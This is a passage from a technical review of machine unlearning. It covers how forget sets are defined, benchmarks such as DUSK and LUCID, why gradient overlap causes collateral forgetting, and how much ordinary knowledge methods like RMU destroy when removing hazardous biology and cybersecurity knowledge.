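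### Retraining needs the boundary first

Retraining from scratch doesn't avoid these problems, because somebody still has to decide what counts as the forgotten data before the retraining starts. The retain-only model has never seen that data, but comparing an unlearned model with the retain-only model can't show whether that decision was a good one.

CommonCanvas, a text-to-image model, was trained only on images with Creative Commons licences, none of which was an unlicensed copy of a copyrighted picture of Mickey Mouse. Bogen and colleagues therefore suggest treating it as a "gold standard" model that has unlearned those pictures. When they prompted it with "Mickey Mouse", it still produced a recognisable Mickey Mouse. Its training data included people's personal photographs, some of them from places like Disney World, where Mickey Mouse is a common sight.

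If an unlearning method turned an ordinary image model into an exact match for CommonCanvas, it would meet the formal definition of perfect unlearning for the copyrighted pictures, but the model would still draw Mickey Mouse. A developer who wanted to remove the character would need to include the holiday photographs in the forget set as well. The condition $\mathcal{L}(\Theta') = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)$ compares two models for a given forget set. It doesn't determine what that set should contain, so a developer can satisfy it with a badly chosen one.

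The same gap undermines an argument that AI companies might use in court. If an artist claims that a model copied their work, the company might retrain the model without the work, get a similar picture anyway, and conclude that the work didn't cause the first one. Bogen and colleagues call this reasoning tempting but incorrect, because other copies of the work, or other people's works based on it, may still be in the training data.

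The CommonCanvas problem is probably worse for hazardous knowledge. Anyone can recognise Mickey Mouse in a picture, but a developer who retrains without a set of virology papers would need an expert to recognise that other documents, alone or in combination, still reveal what those papers contained.

### DUSK and the cost of shared facts

DUSK, a benchmark by Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), is a larger version of the two-document example. They used GPT-4 to invent 120 professors, each with 20 questions and answers on topics such as nationality, office number and favourite theorem. They wrote five documents about these professors in different styles, including an interview and a list. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, and each document also covers 12 who appear nowhere else.

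The task is to unlearn one document. The model should lose that document's wording and the 12 professors who appear only in it, and keep everything about the other 108. It should therefore retain information about 60 of the 72 professors in the forget set.

Jeung and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on all five documents, and a retain-only model on the four documents to be retained. They then tried nine unlearning methods on the first model. Six were versions of gradient ascent and NPO, each used alone, with the usual retain loss, and with a different retain term, marked KL below. The KL term penalises the model for departing from its original predictions on the retain set. The other three were RMU and two methods that work by subtraction. The task-vector method trains a model further on the forget document, measures how the parameters change and subtracts that change from the original parameters.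 TAU first runs gradient ascent on the most strongly memorised passages and then does the same subtraction.

The first three columns give the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, out of 100. The last column is an average over six general benchmarks.

| Model | Only in the forgotten document (lower is better) | Shared facts | Only in the retained documents | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
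| Before unlearning | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 40.3 |
| Retain-only model | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| Gradient ascent + retain loss | 38.2 | 63.7 | 63.6 | 39.0 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 24.9 | 56.2 | 57.4 | 38.6 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 39.5 |
| NPO + retain loss | 27.1 | 54.4 | 51.1 | 37.8 |
| NPO + KL | 30.4 | 52.7 | 52.8 | 37.7 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 39.1 |
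| Task vector | 35.3 | 62.4 | 69.1 | 40.3 |
| TAU | 27.5 | 33.5 | 50.7 | 35.8 |

The retain-only model separates the two kinds of fact almost perfectly, and none of the nine methods comes close. Gradient ascent removes the most, but its score on the unique facts is still more than four times that of the retain-only model, and it loses about half of the shared facts. RMU retains the most shared facts, but also most of the facts it was meant to remove. Most methods stopped the model from reproducing the document's wording, so they came closer to deleting the text than to deleting the facts.

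Compared with the retain-only model, eight of the nine methods lost a larger share of the shared facts than of the facts found only in the retained documents. The task vector method lost 37% of the shared facts and 19% of the others, while RMU lost about a quarter of each. Scores on the general benchmarks changed much less, by 1% to 12%, so a developer who checked only those would have missed most of the damage.

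The table shouldn't serve as a ranking of methods, because Jeung and colleagues stopped each method after the first full pass through the data that brought its score on the retained documents below 70. Every method therefore did some damage before stopping, and some fell far below the threshold. NPO stopped at 69.6 and TAU at 50.7.

Jeung and colleagues also tested whether the unlearned models treat the forgotten document as unfamiliar. A membership inference attack tries to tell from a model's probabilities whether a text was part of its training data, and its success rate, the AUC, can be compared across models:

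$$\text{PrivacyLeak} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{unlearn}(D_f, D_h) - \mathrm{AUC}_{retrain}(D_f, D_h)}{\mathrm{AUC}_{retrain}(D_f, D_h)}.$$

Here $D_h$ describes another 120 invented professors whom neither model has seen. A value of zero means that the unlearned model matches the retain-only model, and a positive value means that the method has suppressed the forgotten document too much. Most methods did this, but NPO suppressed the document too little and still changed the model's behaviour on the retained documents. The formula uses the retain-only model as its reference because most of the forgotten document's facts also appear elsewhere, so even perfect unlearning wouldn't make the document look entirely new.

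DUSK's definition of success suits a request to delete a document, but not the removal of hazardous knowledge, where a developer may want a fact gone however many documents mention it. If one of the 60 shared profiles were instead a recipe for a nerve agent, the retain-only model would still contain the recipe, and DUSK would score the model higher for that.

### How LUCID cleans up an audit

Overlap between forget and retain sets also occurs in real text. MUSE, an older benchmark, tests whether a model has unlearned collections of news articles and books. *From Chaos to Clarity* (Jiang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces LUCID, a benchmark built on MUSE. A program first turns the forget text and the retain text into knowledge graphs, where each fact is a triple of two things and the relation between them, such as (Harry Potter, attends, Hogwarts School). LUCID drops from the forget graph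 every triple that also appears in the retain graph. A language model then writes test questions from each remaining triple and the passage it came from.

This step cut the news collection from 24,763 facts to 16,912 and the books from 41,123 to 27,254, so the model was allowed to keep about a third of the facts that an auditor might have tested. The share was higher for MUSE's own questions, which covered 2,922 facts in the books, of which only 473 remained after this step.

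On the news collection, LUCID produced 126,224 questions without the clean-up and 69,609 with it. Jiang and colleagues used both sets to test models produced by four unlearning methods, and counted the questions the models still answered correctly. With the cleaned-up set, the count was 71–73% lower under a strict test of word overlap and 58–59% lower under a looser test, in which another model judges whether the answer means the same thing.

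Part of this drop reflects the smaller number of questions, but the share of questions that the task-vector model failed by remembering also fell, from 14.4% to 7.0% under the strict test. Among the discarded questions, the share was about 24%. Shared facts had therefore made unlearning look less thorough than it was. Jiang and colleagues at one point say the effect overestimates unlearning, which seems backwards, since a higher score in this audit means the model remembers more.

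The methods don't do well in the cleaned audit, however. The original model answered 4,688 questions correctly under the strict test. Of the four unlearned models, the one that forgot the most still answered 3,702 correctly, and the task-vector model answered 4,853, slightly more than the original.

LUCID's matching has weaknesses that Jiang and colleagues partly acknowledge. It removes a fact only if the two triples are identical, so it can miss paraphrases, and identical triples can mean different things in context. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, 76% of the facts extracted from news were accurate, but only 61% of those from books. LUCID also removes shared facts only from the audit. The unlearning methods had still trained on the whole forget set, including those facts.

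LUCID would also drop a dangerous fact from the audit if it appeared anywhere in the retain set. And it can't test for fact 6, because it generates questions only about facts that the forget text states.

### Whether narrow targets are self-contained

One might object that these examples choose their targets badly, because a developer who worries about biological weapons doesn't need to remove all of biology, and a small enough target might be removable without damaging other knowledge. In the forum post *Deep Forgetting and Unlearning for Safely Scoped LLMs*, scasper (2023) argues for models that know only what their application requires. A developer could build one by "whitelisting", where the model forgets whatever its task doesn't need, or by "blacklisting", where it unlearns particular things. Under the post's criteria, a model that has unlearned bioterrorism should fail a test on making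 novel pathogens but still pass AP Biology, an exam for American high-school students.

A commenter on the post suggests that a developer might be able to separate knowledge of bioweapons from the rest of expert biology. Fictional worlds such as Harry Potter's have fairly clear boundaries with the rest of the training text, whereas many other subjects depend on general physics. The commenter raises the possibility that knowledge of bioweapons forms a small cluster, as the fictional worlds do, but gives no evidence for this. scasper replied that fiction might be a poor test for the same reason it is convenient, since the unlearning that would improve safety probably involves subjects like biotechnology.

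The six facts show that a developer can remove a narrow target cleanly if no remaining document states it and the model can't work it out from what remains. Facts 1 and 2 meet both conditions, so the developer can remove them without losing anything from document B. Similarly, nobody can deduce a password or a stranger's birthday from general knowledge, and the same may be true of an unpublished measurement from a weapons programme. The detailed structure of the smallpox virus probably can't be derived from a textbook either, though a developer would have to find every copy to remove it.

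But a target can be narrow without being self-contained. Mickey Mouse is a single cartoon character, but he remained in CommonCanvas because other pictures showed him. Spiderman is just as narrow, and a model might reassemble him from colours, costumes and human figures. The formula for one toxic molecule is narrower still, but it can be derived from school chemistry. So the commenter's suggestion may hold for some details of weapons work but not others. A developer can search the training data for other copies, but has to test the model to find out what it can derive.

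The reply is even weaker for skills. Another commenter observed that it seems possible to remove GPT-4's knowledge of coding, even though that knowledge doesn't reduce to a list of facts. That may be right about coding as a whole, but a developer worried about dual use wants a model that can find security flaws to repair them and not to exploit them. Both tasks draw on much the same skill.

scasper also asks that the model shouldn't help a would-be bioterrorist who shows it relevant papers, although retrieving what the papers say would probably be fine. This pulls against the AP Biology requirement. A model that understands biology well enough to pass the exam has some of the understanding it needs to work with those papers, and the more capable the model, the harder it will be to satisfy both demands.

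Deprecated APIs, which are functions that a software library's maintainers have told programmers to stop using, make an unusually clear target for unlearning. One example is `torch.svd`, which `torch.linalg.svd` has replaced. In *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) tried to make models for writing code forget these functions. A program can decide whether an output belongs to the target by checking whether it contains the old function. To make sure there was something to forget, Liu and colleagues sampled five completions for each piece of code and kept the example only if at least one completion used the old function. This gave them more than 7,000 examples.

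All eight methods tested on three small models still showed a trade-off between forgetting the old functions and preserving other code. Gradient ascent and SimNPO suppressed the old functions strongly but did more damage to other code, while NPO did less damage and forgot less. Gradient difference struck the best balance. Functions retired after the model's training data ended were considerably harder to remove than those retired earlier, although they were no broader as targets.

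Unlearning may still work for bioweapons knowledge, because a rare laboratory technique may have fewer ties to the model's other knowledge than these functions, which programmers use in the middle of ordinary code. But the result does mean that even when a developer can specify exactly which outputs to remove, the knowledge behind them may not be as neatly separated inside the model.

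## Why forgetting spreads to useful knowledge

The deprecated functions were an unusually clear target, but the unlearning methods still damaged the model's knowledge of other code. This is collateral forgetting, the loss of knowledge that nobody meant to remove. It happens because different facts depend on some of the same parameters. An update that makes one answer less likely therefore shifts other answers too, by an amount that can be worked out with a little calculus.

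### One step of gradient ascent

Write $L_f$ and $L_r$ for the model's average loss on the forget set and the retain set. Each has a gradient, $g_f$ or $g_r$, which lists how fast that loss rises as each parameter increases. If the parameters change by a small amount $\Delta\theta$, then

$$\Delta L_f \approx g_f\cdot\Delta\theta, \qquad \Delta L_r \approx g_r\cdot\Delta\theta.$$

Gradient ascent on the forget loss takes the step $\Delta\theta = h\,g_f$, where $h$ is the step size. Substituting this gives

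$$\Delta L_f \approx h\,\|g_f\|^2, \qquad \Delta L_r \approx h\,(g_r\cdot g_f) = h\,\|g_r\|\,\|g_f\|\cos\varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients.

The inner product $g_r\cdot g_f$ multiplies the gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. A parameter that affects only one of the losses contributes nothing. One that affects both can add to the sum or subtract from it, so sharing parameters doesn't always cause damage. Unlearning raises the retain loss when the sum is positive, which means that training on the forget set would also lower the retain loss. *UNO* (2025), a paper on unlearning, reports a cosine of about 0.8 between the two gradients in its generative models before unlearning began.

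### The price of protecting the retain set

A developer could try to subtract the harmful part of the step. Projecting $g_f$ so that it is perpendicular to $g_r$ gives

$$g_\perp = g_f - \frac{g_f\cdot g_r}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r.$$

A step along $g_\perp$ leaves the retain loss unchanged to first order, because $g_r\cdot g_\perp = 0$. Its effect on the forget loss is

$$\Delta L_f \approx h\,(g_f\cdot g_\perp) = h\left(\|g_f\|^2 - \frac{(g_f\cdot g_r)^2}{\|g_r\|^2}\right) = h\,\|g_f\|^2\,(1-\cos^2\varphi).$$

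With a cosine of 0.2, the projected step keeps 96% of the original step's effect on the forget loss. It keeps 36% with the 0.8 from *UNO*, and only 19% with a cosine of 0.9. Part of the reduction occurs because the projected step is shorter. Stretching it back to its original length raises the share to $\sin\varphi$, or 98%, 60% and 44%, but a longer step is also less accurate.

*Go Beyond Your Means* (2025) proposes a projection method and notes that projection could leave little of the forget gradient when it aligns with the retain gradient. It reports that the cosine between the two gradients stayed away from zero throughout unlearning in an image classifier, and concludes that they weren't highly aligned. But a non-zero cosine only shows that the gradients weren't perpendicular.

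These formulas hold only for small steps because they ignore a term that depends on the curvature of the loss and grows with the square of the step. For a projected step, the first-order change in the retain loss is zero, so any damage comes from the ignored term and can build up over hundreds of steps. *Geometric-disentangelment Unlearning* (2025) therefore claims only that its projection removes the overlap "to first order".

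The projection also protects only the retain examples used to compute $g_r$, and only on average, so some can get worse while others improve. Knowledge outside the retain set has its own gradient, $g_a$. The procedure doesn't ensure that $g_a\cdot g_\perp$ is zero, so the projected step can still damage that knowledge.

### When damage is unavoidable

Projection is one way of choosing a step, and a better choice might forget the target while improving the retained knowledge. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, worked out the best possible choice. They look for the step that does the least harm to the retain set while guaranteeing some progress on the forget set:

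$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\; g_r\cdot\Delta\theta \quad\text{subject to}\quad g_f\cdot\Delta\theta \ge Q, \quad \|\Delta\theta\|\le R.$$

$Q$ is the rise in forget loss that the developer demands from each step, and $R$ is the longest step allowed. They define the hardness of unlearning as the inner product of the gradients, $\kappa = g_r\cdot g_f$, and prove that, for gradients of fixed length, the smallest achievable cost never falls as $\kappa$ rises. Two thresholds divide the cases:

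$$\kappa_1 = -\frac{Q\,\|g_r\|}{R}, \qquad \kappa_2 = \|g_r\|\sqrt{\|g_f\|^2 - \frac{Q^2}{R^2}}.$$

Up to $\kappa_1$, the two aims agree closely enough that ordinary training on the retain set produces the required forgetting. Between $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$, they conflict, but some allowed step still achieves both. Above $\kappa_2$, every step that produces enough forgetting also raises the retain loss. For positive $\kappa$, staying below $\kappa_2$ means that $Q \le R\,\|g_f\|\sin\varphi$, where the right-hand side is the forgetting that the projected step achieves when scaled to length $R$.

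For example, let both gradients have length 1 and let $Q$ be half of the most that any step could achieve. Then $\kappa_1$ is −0.5 and $\kappa_2$ is about 0.87. At a cosine of 0.8, the best step still lowers the retain loss, but only 12% as much as a step devoted entirely to lowering it would. At 0.9, every acceptable step raises the retain loss. If the developer demands 90% of the maximum instead of half, $\kappa_2$ falls to 0.44.

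Chen and colleagues turned this into an algorithm, HAMU. At each iteration, it draws a batch from each set, computes both gradients and compares $\kappa$ with the thresholds. If $\kappa$ is below $\kappa_1$, it takes an ordinary training step on the retain batch. If $\kappa$ is between the thresholds, it moves along $g_f$ just far enough to gain $Q$ and uses the rest of the step to lower the retain loss in a perpendicular direction. If $\kappa$ is above $\kappa_2$, it stops. A second version, HAMU-U, instead guarantees an improvement on the retain set and forgets as much as it can.

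The theory assumes the linear approximation holds. Chen and colleagues estimate its error at under 1% for their learning rate, but that estimate is for a step's effect on the example that produced the step. In one language-model experiment, HAMU-U slightly worsened the retain loss it was supposed to improve, and a smaller learning rate fixed this.

The damage is also "unavoidable" only within a single step. Even past $\kappa_2$, a method could accept some damage and repair it later. In the DUSK experiments, retraining produced a model that had lost the unique facts and kept the shared ones, so the model developers want can exist even when no small step leads towards it.

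Chen and colleagues tested the measure on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. In the easiest case, the forget set was one whole class. They made the task harder by replacing a quarter, a half, three quarters or all of the forget set with pictures drawn at random from the whole collection. Their estimate of $\kappa$ rose almost linearly with the share replaced (correlations of 0.99). With three quarters replaced, only the HAMU versions made real progress on one aim without harming the other, and with all of the set replaced, they failed too.

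This last failure is partly due to the goal of raising the forget loss. A model trained only on the retained data, which includes other pictures of cats and ships, would still recognise most of the deleted ones, so retraining wouldn't produce the result that this goal requires.

The language-model experiment used Llama-2-7B-chat and a version of TOFU with 400 questions to forget and 3,600 to retain. Adding paraphrases of the 400 forget questions to the retain set raised average hardness from 0.00040 to 0.00061. These figures can't be compared with the 0.8 from *UNO*, which is a cosine, because $\kappa$ also depends on the lengths of the gradients.

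Another run used a standard optimiser and three passes through the data. The first two columns give the percentage of answer tokens the model predicted correctly. SCRUB is an older method that pushes the model away from its original predictions on the forget set and keeps it close to them on the retain set.

| Method | Retained questions | Forgotten questions | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 92.4 | 90.7 | 0.78 |
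| More training on the retain set | 99.7 | 94.1 | 0.97 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 76.9 | 48.5 | 0.19 |
| SCRUB | 87.8 | 56.2 | 0.58 |
| HAMU | 97.6 | 75.4 | 0.91 |
| HAMU-U | 93.1 | 66.3 | 0.79 |

Only the two HAMU versions did better than the original model in all three columns. But they forgot less than the other unlearning methods, and HAMU still predicted three quarters of the tokens it was meant to forget. Its higher utility comes at least partly from further training on the retain set, which raised utility even more on its own.

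### Why the nearest knowledge suffers most

An average retain loss doesn't show where the damage falls. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, worked this out for linear regression, where a model predicts $x\cdot\theta$ for an input $x$. Gradient ascent on a single deleted point $x_f$ moves the parameters only along $x_f$. It therefore changes the prediction for another point $x_q$ in proportion to $x_q\cdot x_f$. Compared with retraining, the expected extra squared error on a retained point is

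$$(x_q\cdot x_f)^2\, c\,\sigma^2$$

plus a remainder that shrinks as the dataset grows. Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the data, and $c$ depends on the deleted point and the unlearning procedure but not on $x_q$. If the points have length 1, one with a similarity of 0.9 to the deleted point suffers nine times as much damage as one with a similarity of 0.3.

The square appears because regression starts from the exact minimum of the training loss. At that minimum, the gradients of the forget and retain sets cancel, so the first small ascent step on the forget loss slightly lowers the average retain loss. The damage comes from the curvature term and grows as the model moves away from the minimum. A low or negative cosine at the start therefore does not guarantee safety, and Chen and colleagues found that hardness increased as unlearning went on.

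Dolgova and Stich saw the same pattern in a classifier of handwritten digits. After it unlearned the digit 9, its accuracy fell most, compared with a model retrained without 9s, on the digits whose internal representations were closest to those of 9.

The paper also studies a simplified method that trains the model on random labels for the forget set and correct labels for the whole retain set. In the limit, the model agrees with a model retrained without the forget set on every retained training example, but it can still disagree on new inputs that resemble the forgotten ones. A developer who checks only the retain set would see no damage.

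In language models the evidence is mostly correlational. *TOFU* (2024), which introduced the benchmark of that name, called the effect "knowledge entanglement" and reported that scores fell fastest on questions about the invented authors the model was not meant to forget. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) measured distance inside the model and found that answers changed most for the retain questions nearest the forget set. *GONE* (2026) divided retained facts into quarters by their similarity to the forgotten ones. The model gave the correct answer a 10% lower probability in the most similar quarter than in the least similar.

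*What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) scored facts by their connections to other facts. Before unlearning, models recalled well-connected facts more easily, with average correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. After unlearning by gradient ascent with a KL term, the correlation was negative in all eight combinations of model and subject, ranging from −0.14 to −0.25, so better-connected facts were less likely to survive. These negative correlations are weak, and the strongest accounts for only about 6% of the variation between facts.

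### What makes the gradients overlap

The simplest explanation is that dangerous and useful texts share vocabulary. A paper on making a virus more transmissible uses many of the same words as a paper on vaccines, and gradient ascent lowers the probability of every token in a forget passage, including the harmless ones. This is plausible, but none of the experiments above separates the effect of shared wording from that of related meaning.

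Changes to the early layers may also spread forgetting, since every text passes through those layers. If they handle general features of language and science, changing them will affect many subjects at once. RMU makes its changes fairly early in the network. Chen and colleagues got better results when they gave each layer its own forgetting target, which suggests that layers differ in how much they can contribute. That result doesn't show that the early layers cause the most collateral forgetting, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

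Superposition is an explanation from interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. A layer with $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so a model that represents more than $d$ features there must give some of them overlapping directions. For example, three features in a plane can be at most 120 degrees apart, which gives each pair a cosine of −0.5. Moving the activations along one feature's direction then shifts the reading on each of the others by half as much, even if the features are unrelated.

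*Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) makes this measurable by calling two entities superposed when their representations align beyond a threshold in at least one layer. It argues that updating one will shift the other. The cause of the alignment is harder to establish. Two virologists may have similar representations because the model lacks the capacity to separate them or because both are virologists. Overlap caused by limited capacity should shrink in a larger model, whereas overlap caused by related meanings would remain at any size.

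In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested whether the overlap causes damage. Earlier studies had varied the data or the unlearning method, but Wybitul and colleagues kept both fixed and varied the model. They trained six small models, each with 254 million parameters, on English Wikipedia and reserved a few parameters in every layer for biology. During special training steps, biology articles could update only the reserved parameters. On a tenth of the other text, the researchers switched those parameters off so that the model learned to work without them. The six models used these steps for between 0% and 100% of training. The more a model used them, the further apart its final-layer representations of biology and other subjects became.

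The researchers then made every model unlearn biology by three methods and compared the harm to other subjects at the same level of forgetting. With a weighted form of gradient ascent, the harm in the most separated models was about a quarter of that in the ordinary model. The ratio was similar for RMU, though RMU did very little harm to begin with. With the third method, which trains on the retain set while pushing the parameters away from their original values, the harm in the ordinary model was only about 1.3 times that in the most separated models, and the error ranges overlapped. Medicine, chemistry and earth science, which the researchers left out of the unlearning data, were harmed more than the retained subjects. Separation also reduced the harm to these three subjects under the other two methods, but the results for RMU were less clear.

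This is the best evidence that overlap is a cause and not just a symptom. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) supports it with another intervention. Separating the representations first, without trying to make the model forget anything, made the same unlearning method work better afterwards. But Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have altered other properties of the models. Location is an obvious candidate, because the procedure also gathers biology knowledge into a small group of parameters. They also measured only the final layer, so they can't distinguish superposition from shared early layers.

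### How the training text was worded

The overlap also depends on how the training text presents the facts. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned models on invented people and authors, stating each fact either once or in three wordings. Paraphrasing only the facts to be forgotten made unlearning harder, presumably because the method had to suppress several routes to the same fact. Unlearning became easier when they paraphrased only the retained facts, and it also improved overall when they paraphrased both.

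In an earlier version of the study (Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025), paraphrasing everything matched or improved the main score in 44 of 48 comparisons, but often by only a few hundredths. The score is the area under a curve of retained against forgotten knowledge, where 0.5 means that both disappear at the same rate and higher is better.

In the same study, Wu and colleagues tested facts that share a passage by training models on short biographies and then trying to remove single facts. Most scores were close to 0.5, so the methods removed the rest of the biography about as fast as the target fact. Removing everything about 12 people, rather than single facts, raised the scores by 0.02 to 0.13. Writing each fact as its own sentence, while still targeting single facts, raised them by 0.09 to 0.14. The separate sentences still repeated the same names, so this gain seems to come from separating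 the facts rather than from removing shared vocabulary.

Scientific papers are more like the interwoven biographies, because they surround a dangerous detail with ordinary methods and background. Wu and colleagues suggest rewriting training data to separate likely targets from everything else, but a developer would have to know the targets before training. Their result on paraphrased retain facts is more encouraging for general virology, which textbooks and websites explain in thousands of ways. A specialised but harmless technique that only a few papers describe would have less protection. The experiments used invented facts added by fine-tuning, so it is still unclear whether this holds for knowledge from pretraining.

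## How much useful knowledge is lost

The best-known measurement on knowledge from pretraining comes from the 2024 paper in which Li and colleagues introduced RMU and the WMDP questions. They reported that RMU lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions to close to chance, and lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, by only a point or two. An appendix lists scores for four MMLU subjects close to the unlearned ones, and two of those scores fell by between 16 and 38 points.

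### RMU and the nearest subjects

Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers before and after unlearning.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
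| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

Blind guessing scores 25%, so only the part of a score above 25% is evidence of knowledge. On Zephyr-7B, RMU removed 84% of that part for hazardous biology, 97% for virology, half for computer security and 3% for MMLU as a whole. By this measure, the model lost a larger share of its ordinary virology knowledge than of the hazardous biology knowledge RMU was meant to remove. After RMU, Yi-34B scored below 25% on virology, while Mixtral kept a little over a third of the part of its virology score above 25%.

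The overall score barely changes because MMLU covers 57 subjects. If each counted equally, the collapse in virology would lower Zephyr's average by less than half a point, and the fall in computer security would lower it by about a third of a point. A developer who saw only the average would have no reason to suspect either loss.

The choice of retain set may explain the loss of virology knowledge, since general Wikipedia text did little to protect it. Poor hyperparameter tuning probably isn't the cause, because Li and colleagues searched over the layer to change, the number of updates and the weight of the retain loss.

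The biology collection that they prepared and then left out might not have helped much either. They built it by sampling general biology papers and excluding any that contained keywords from their biosecurity topics, which must have removed many of the papers closest to virology. When they used the collection to check Yi-34B, the model's activations on it stayed about the same size after unlearning. They took this as a sign that RMU preserves benign knowledge, but the model's virology score fell from 57.2% to 22.3%.

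*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) tested RMU with WMDP's own retain collections instead of Wikipedia, and measured how much those collections overlap with the forget collections. On average, 20.8% of the words in a benign biology passage also appeared in a given forget passage, as did 5.5% of its word pairs. Common words like "the" must account for much of the 20.8%, so that figure overstates how similar the subjects are.

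Li and colleagues saw a similar loss in subjects unrelated to weapons. When they used a set of textbooks to make Zephyr-7B unlearn law, its accuracy on law fell from 56.7% to 27.8%, and its accuracy on jurisprudence, which they wanted to keep, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. The losses were smaller for econometrics, which fell from 45.6% to 41.2% after the model unlearned economics, and for mathematics, which fell from 34.6% to 29.2% after it unlearned physics. The same method can therefore be fairly precise or very imprecise, depending on which subjects are closely related to the target.

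The older methods in the same comparison offered no better trade-off. After SCRUB, Zephyr scored 40.3% on virology but also 43.8% on hazardous biology, so it kept roughly half its knowledge of each subject. SCRUB also reduced the model's conversation rating on MT-Bench from 7.33 to 1.43.

### Searching for knowledge holes

MMLU is a fixed set of multiple-choice questions with four options each. A model might do well on it and still fail open questions on subjects it doesn't cover. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) searches for such questions. It defines a knowledge hole as a valid question that the original model answers well but the unlearned model answers badly, and that can't be answered from the information in the forget set.

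One of the two searches was for "adjacent knowledge". A language model wrote harmless questions around keywords from the forget set. If a forget example describes mixing two substances to make a bomb, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking.

For latent knowledge (distinct from the latent information discussed earlier), Ko and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Llama-2-7B to write questions that the unlearned model fails. A judge model gave the highest reward when the unlearned model answered a valid question with gibberish, and no reward when the question was invalid. Other reward terms encouraged variety, so that Llama-2-7B wouldn't repeat one successful trick. Ko and colleagues kept the questions that earned the top reward. In both searches, GPT-4o mini then discarded invalid questions and any that a forget text could help answer. Finally, the researchers removed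 near-duplicates from the latent-knowledge questions.

They tested four methods. For RMU, they used the unlearned Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released. For the other three, they started from Mistral-7B-Instruct and trained it to unlearn 50 harmful examples about subjects such as drugs and weapons. Those three methods were gradient ascent with a KL term, NPO with a retain loss, and LLMU, which combines gradient ascent with training the model to give irrelevant answers to harmful prompts. Their retain set was TruthfulQA, 817 questions that test for common misconceptions. Training ran until a classifier found no harmful answers to the forget prompts.

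A judge model then rated each answer from 1 to 10, where a 1 usually means an incomplete answer or gibberish. The first two columns give the share of answers rated 1.

| Method | Adjacent questions | Latent questions | MT-Bench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 7.26 → 6.96 | 58.5 → 57.4 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 75.2% | 89.4% | 6.70 → 5.49 | 53.5 → 51.6 |
| NPO + retain loss | 31.7% | 82.3% | 6.70 → 6.04 | 53.5 → 53.6 |
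| LLMU | 38.5% | 89.4% | 6.70 → 5.08 | 53.5 → 51.2 |

Before unlearning, none of the adjacent answers and at most 1% of the latent ones received a score of 1. MMLU again shows almost no damage, but MT-Bench, where the model has to write its answers, shows some for the three methods applied to Mistral.

The 98.7% figure represents failures on 74 of 75 questions, and the search had selected all 75 because the model failed them. It shows that such questions exist and that the failures are repeatable, but not how often an ordinary user would encounter one. The adjacent column is a better guide to that, because the question writer worked from keywords without knowing how the unlearned model would respond. For RMU, that column shows 48 failures in 105 questions.

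In one respect, the adjacent test understates how much useful knowledge RMU removes. The biology papers in its forget set contain a lot of harmless material, and the filter removed most of the 1,000 questions that Ko and colleagues started with. If a forget paper defines COVID-19, a harmless question about that definition doesn't count as a knowledge hole, even though a doctor who couldn't get an answer would have lost something useful.

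The methods also differ in which knowledge they damage. RMU's latent failures cluster around vaccines, viral diagnostics, treatments and the evolution of viruses. When asked how virology relates to molecular biology and medicine, the RMU model produced disconnected words. The other methods also failed on food, education and folklore, and the NPO model couldn't explain how to catch a butterfly. RMU seems to concentrate its damage on subjects close to the target, which a general benchmark has few questions about.

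RMU trains the model to produce meaningless activations when it reads hazardous passages, and a question full of virological terms may trigger the same response. This may be why the model answers in gibberish. Losing some facts would not easily explain it, since a person who had forgotten virology could still say so. The knowledge may still be in the parameters, but the person asking can't use it.

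### How much of the damage comes from stopping too late

Ko and colleagues saved the LLMU model at several points during unlearning, and the results suggest that the stopping rule matters a great deal. At step 600, two of the 50 answers to the forget prompts (4%) were still harmful, and only 0.6% of adjacent answers got the lowest rating. By step 740, none of the answers to the forget prompts were harmful, but 38.5% of adjacent answers got the lowest rating and MT-Bench had dropped from 6.32 to 5.08. Almost all of the measured adjacent damage therefore occurred while the method was removing the last two harmful answers.

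A developer who could handle those two answers another way would have sacrificed far less useful knowledge. But the search for latent questions still succeeded at step 600, with an average rating of 1.27, so stopping early did not entirely prevent holes.

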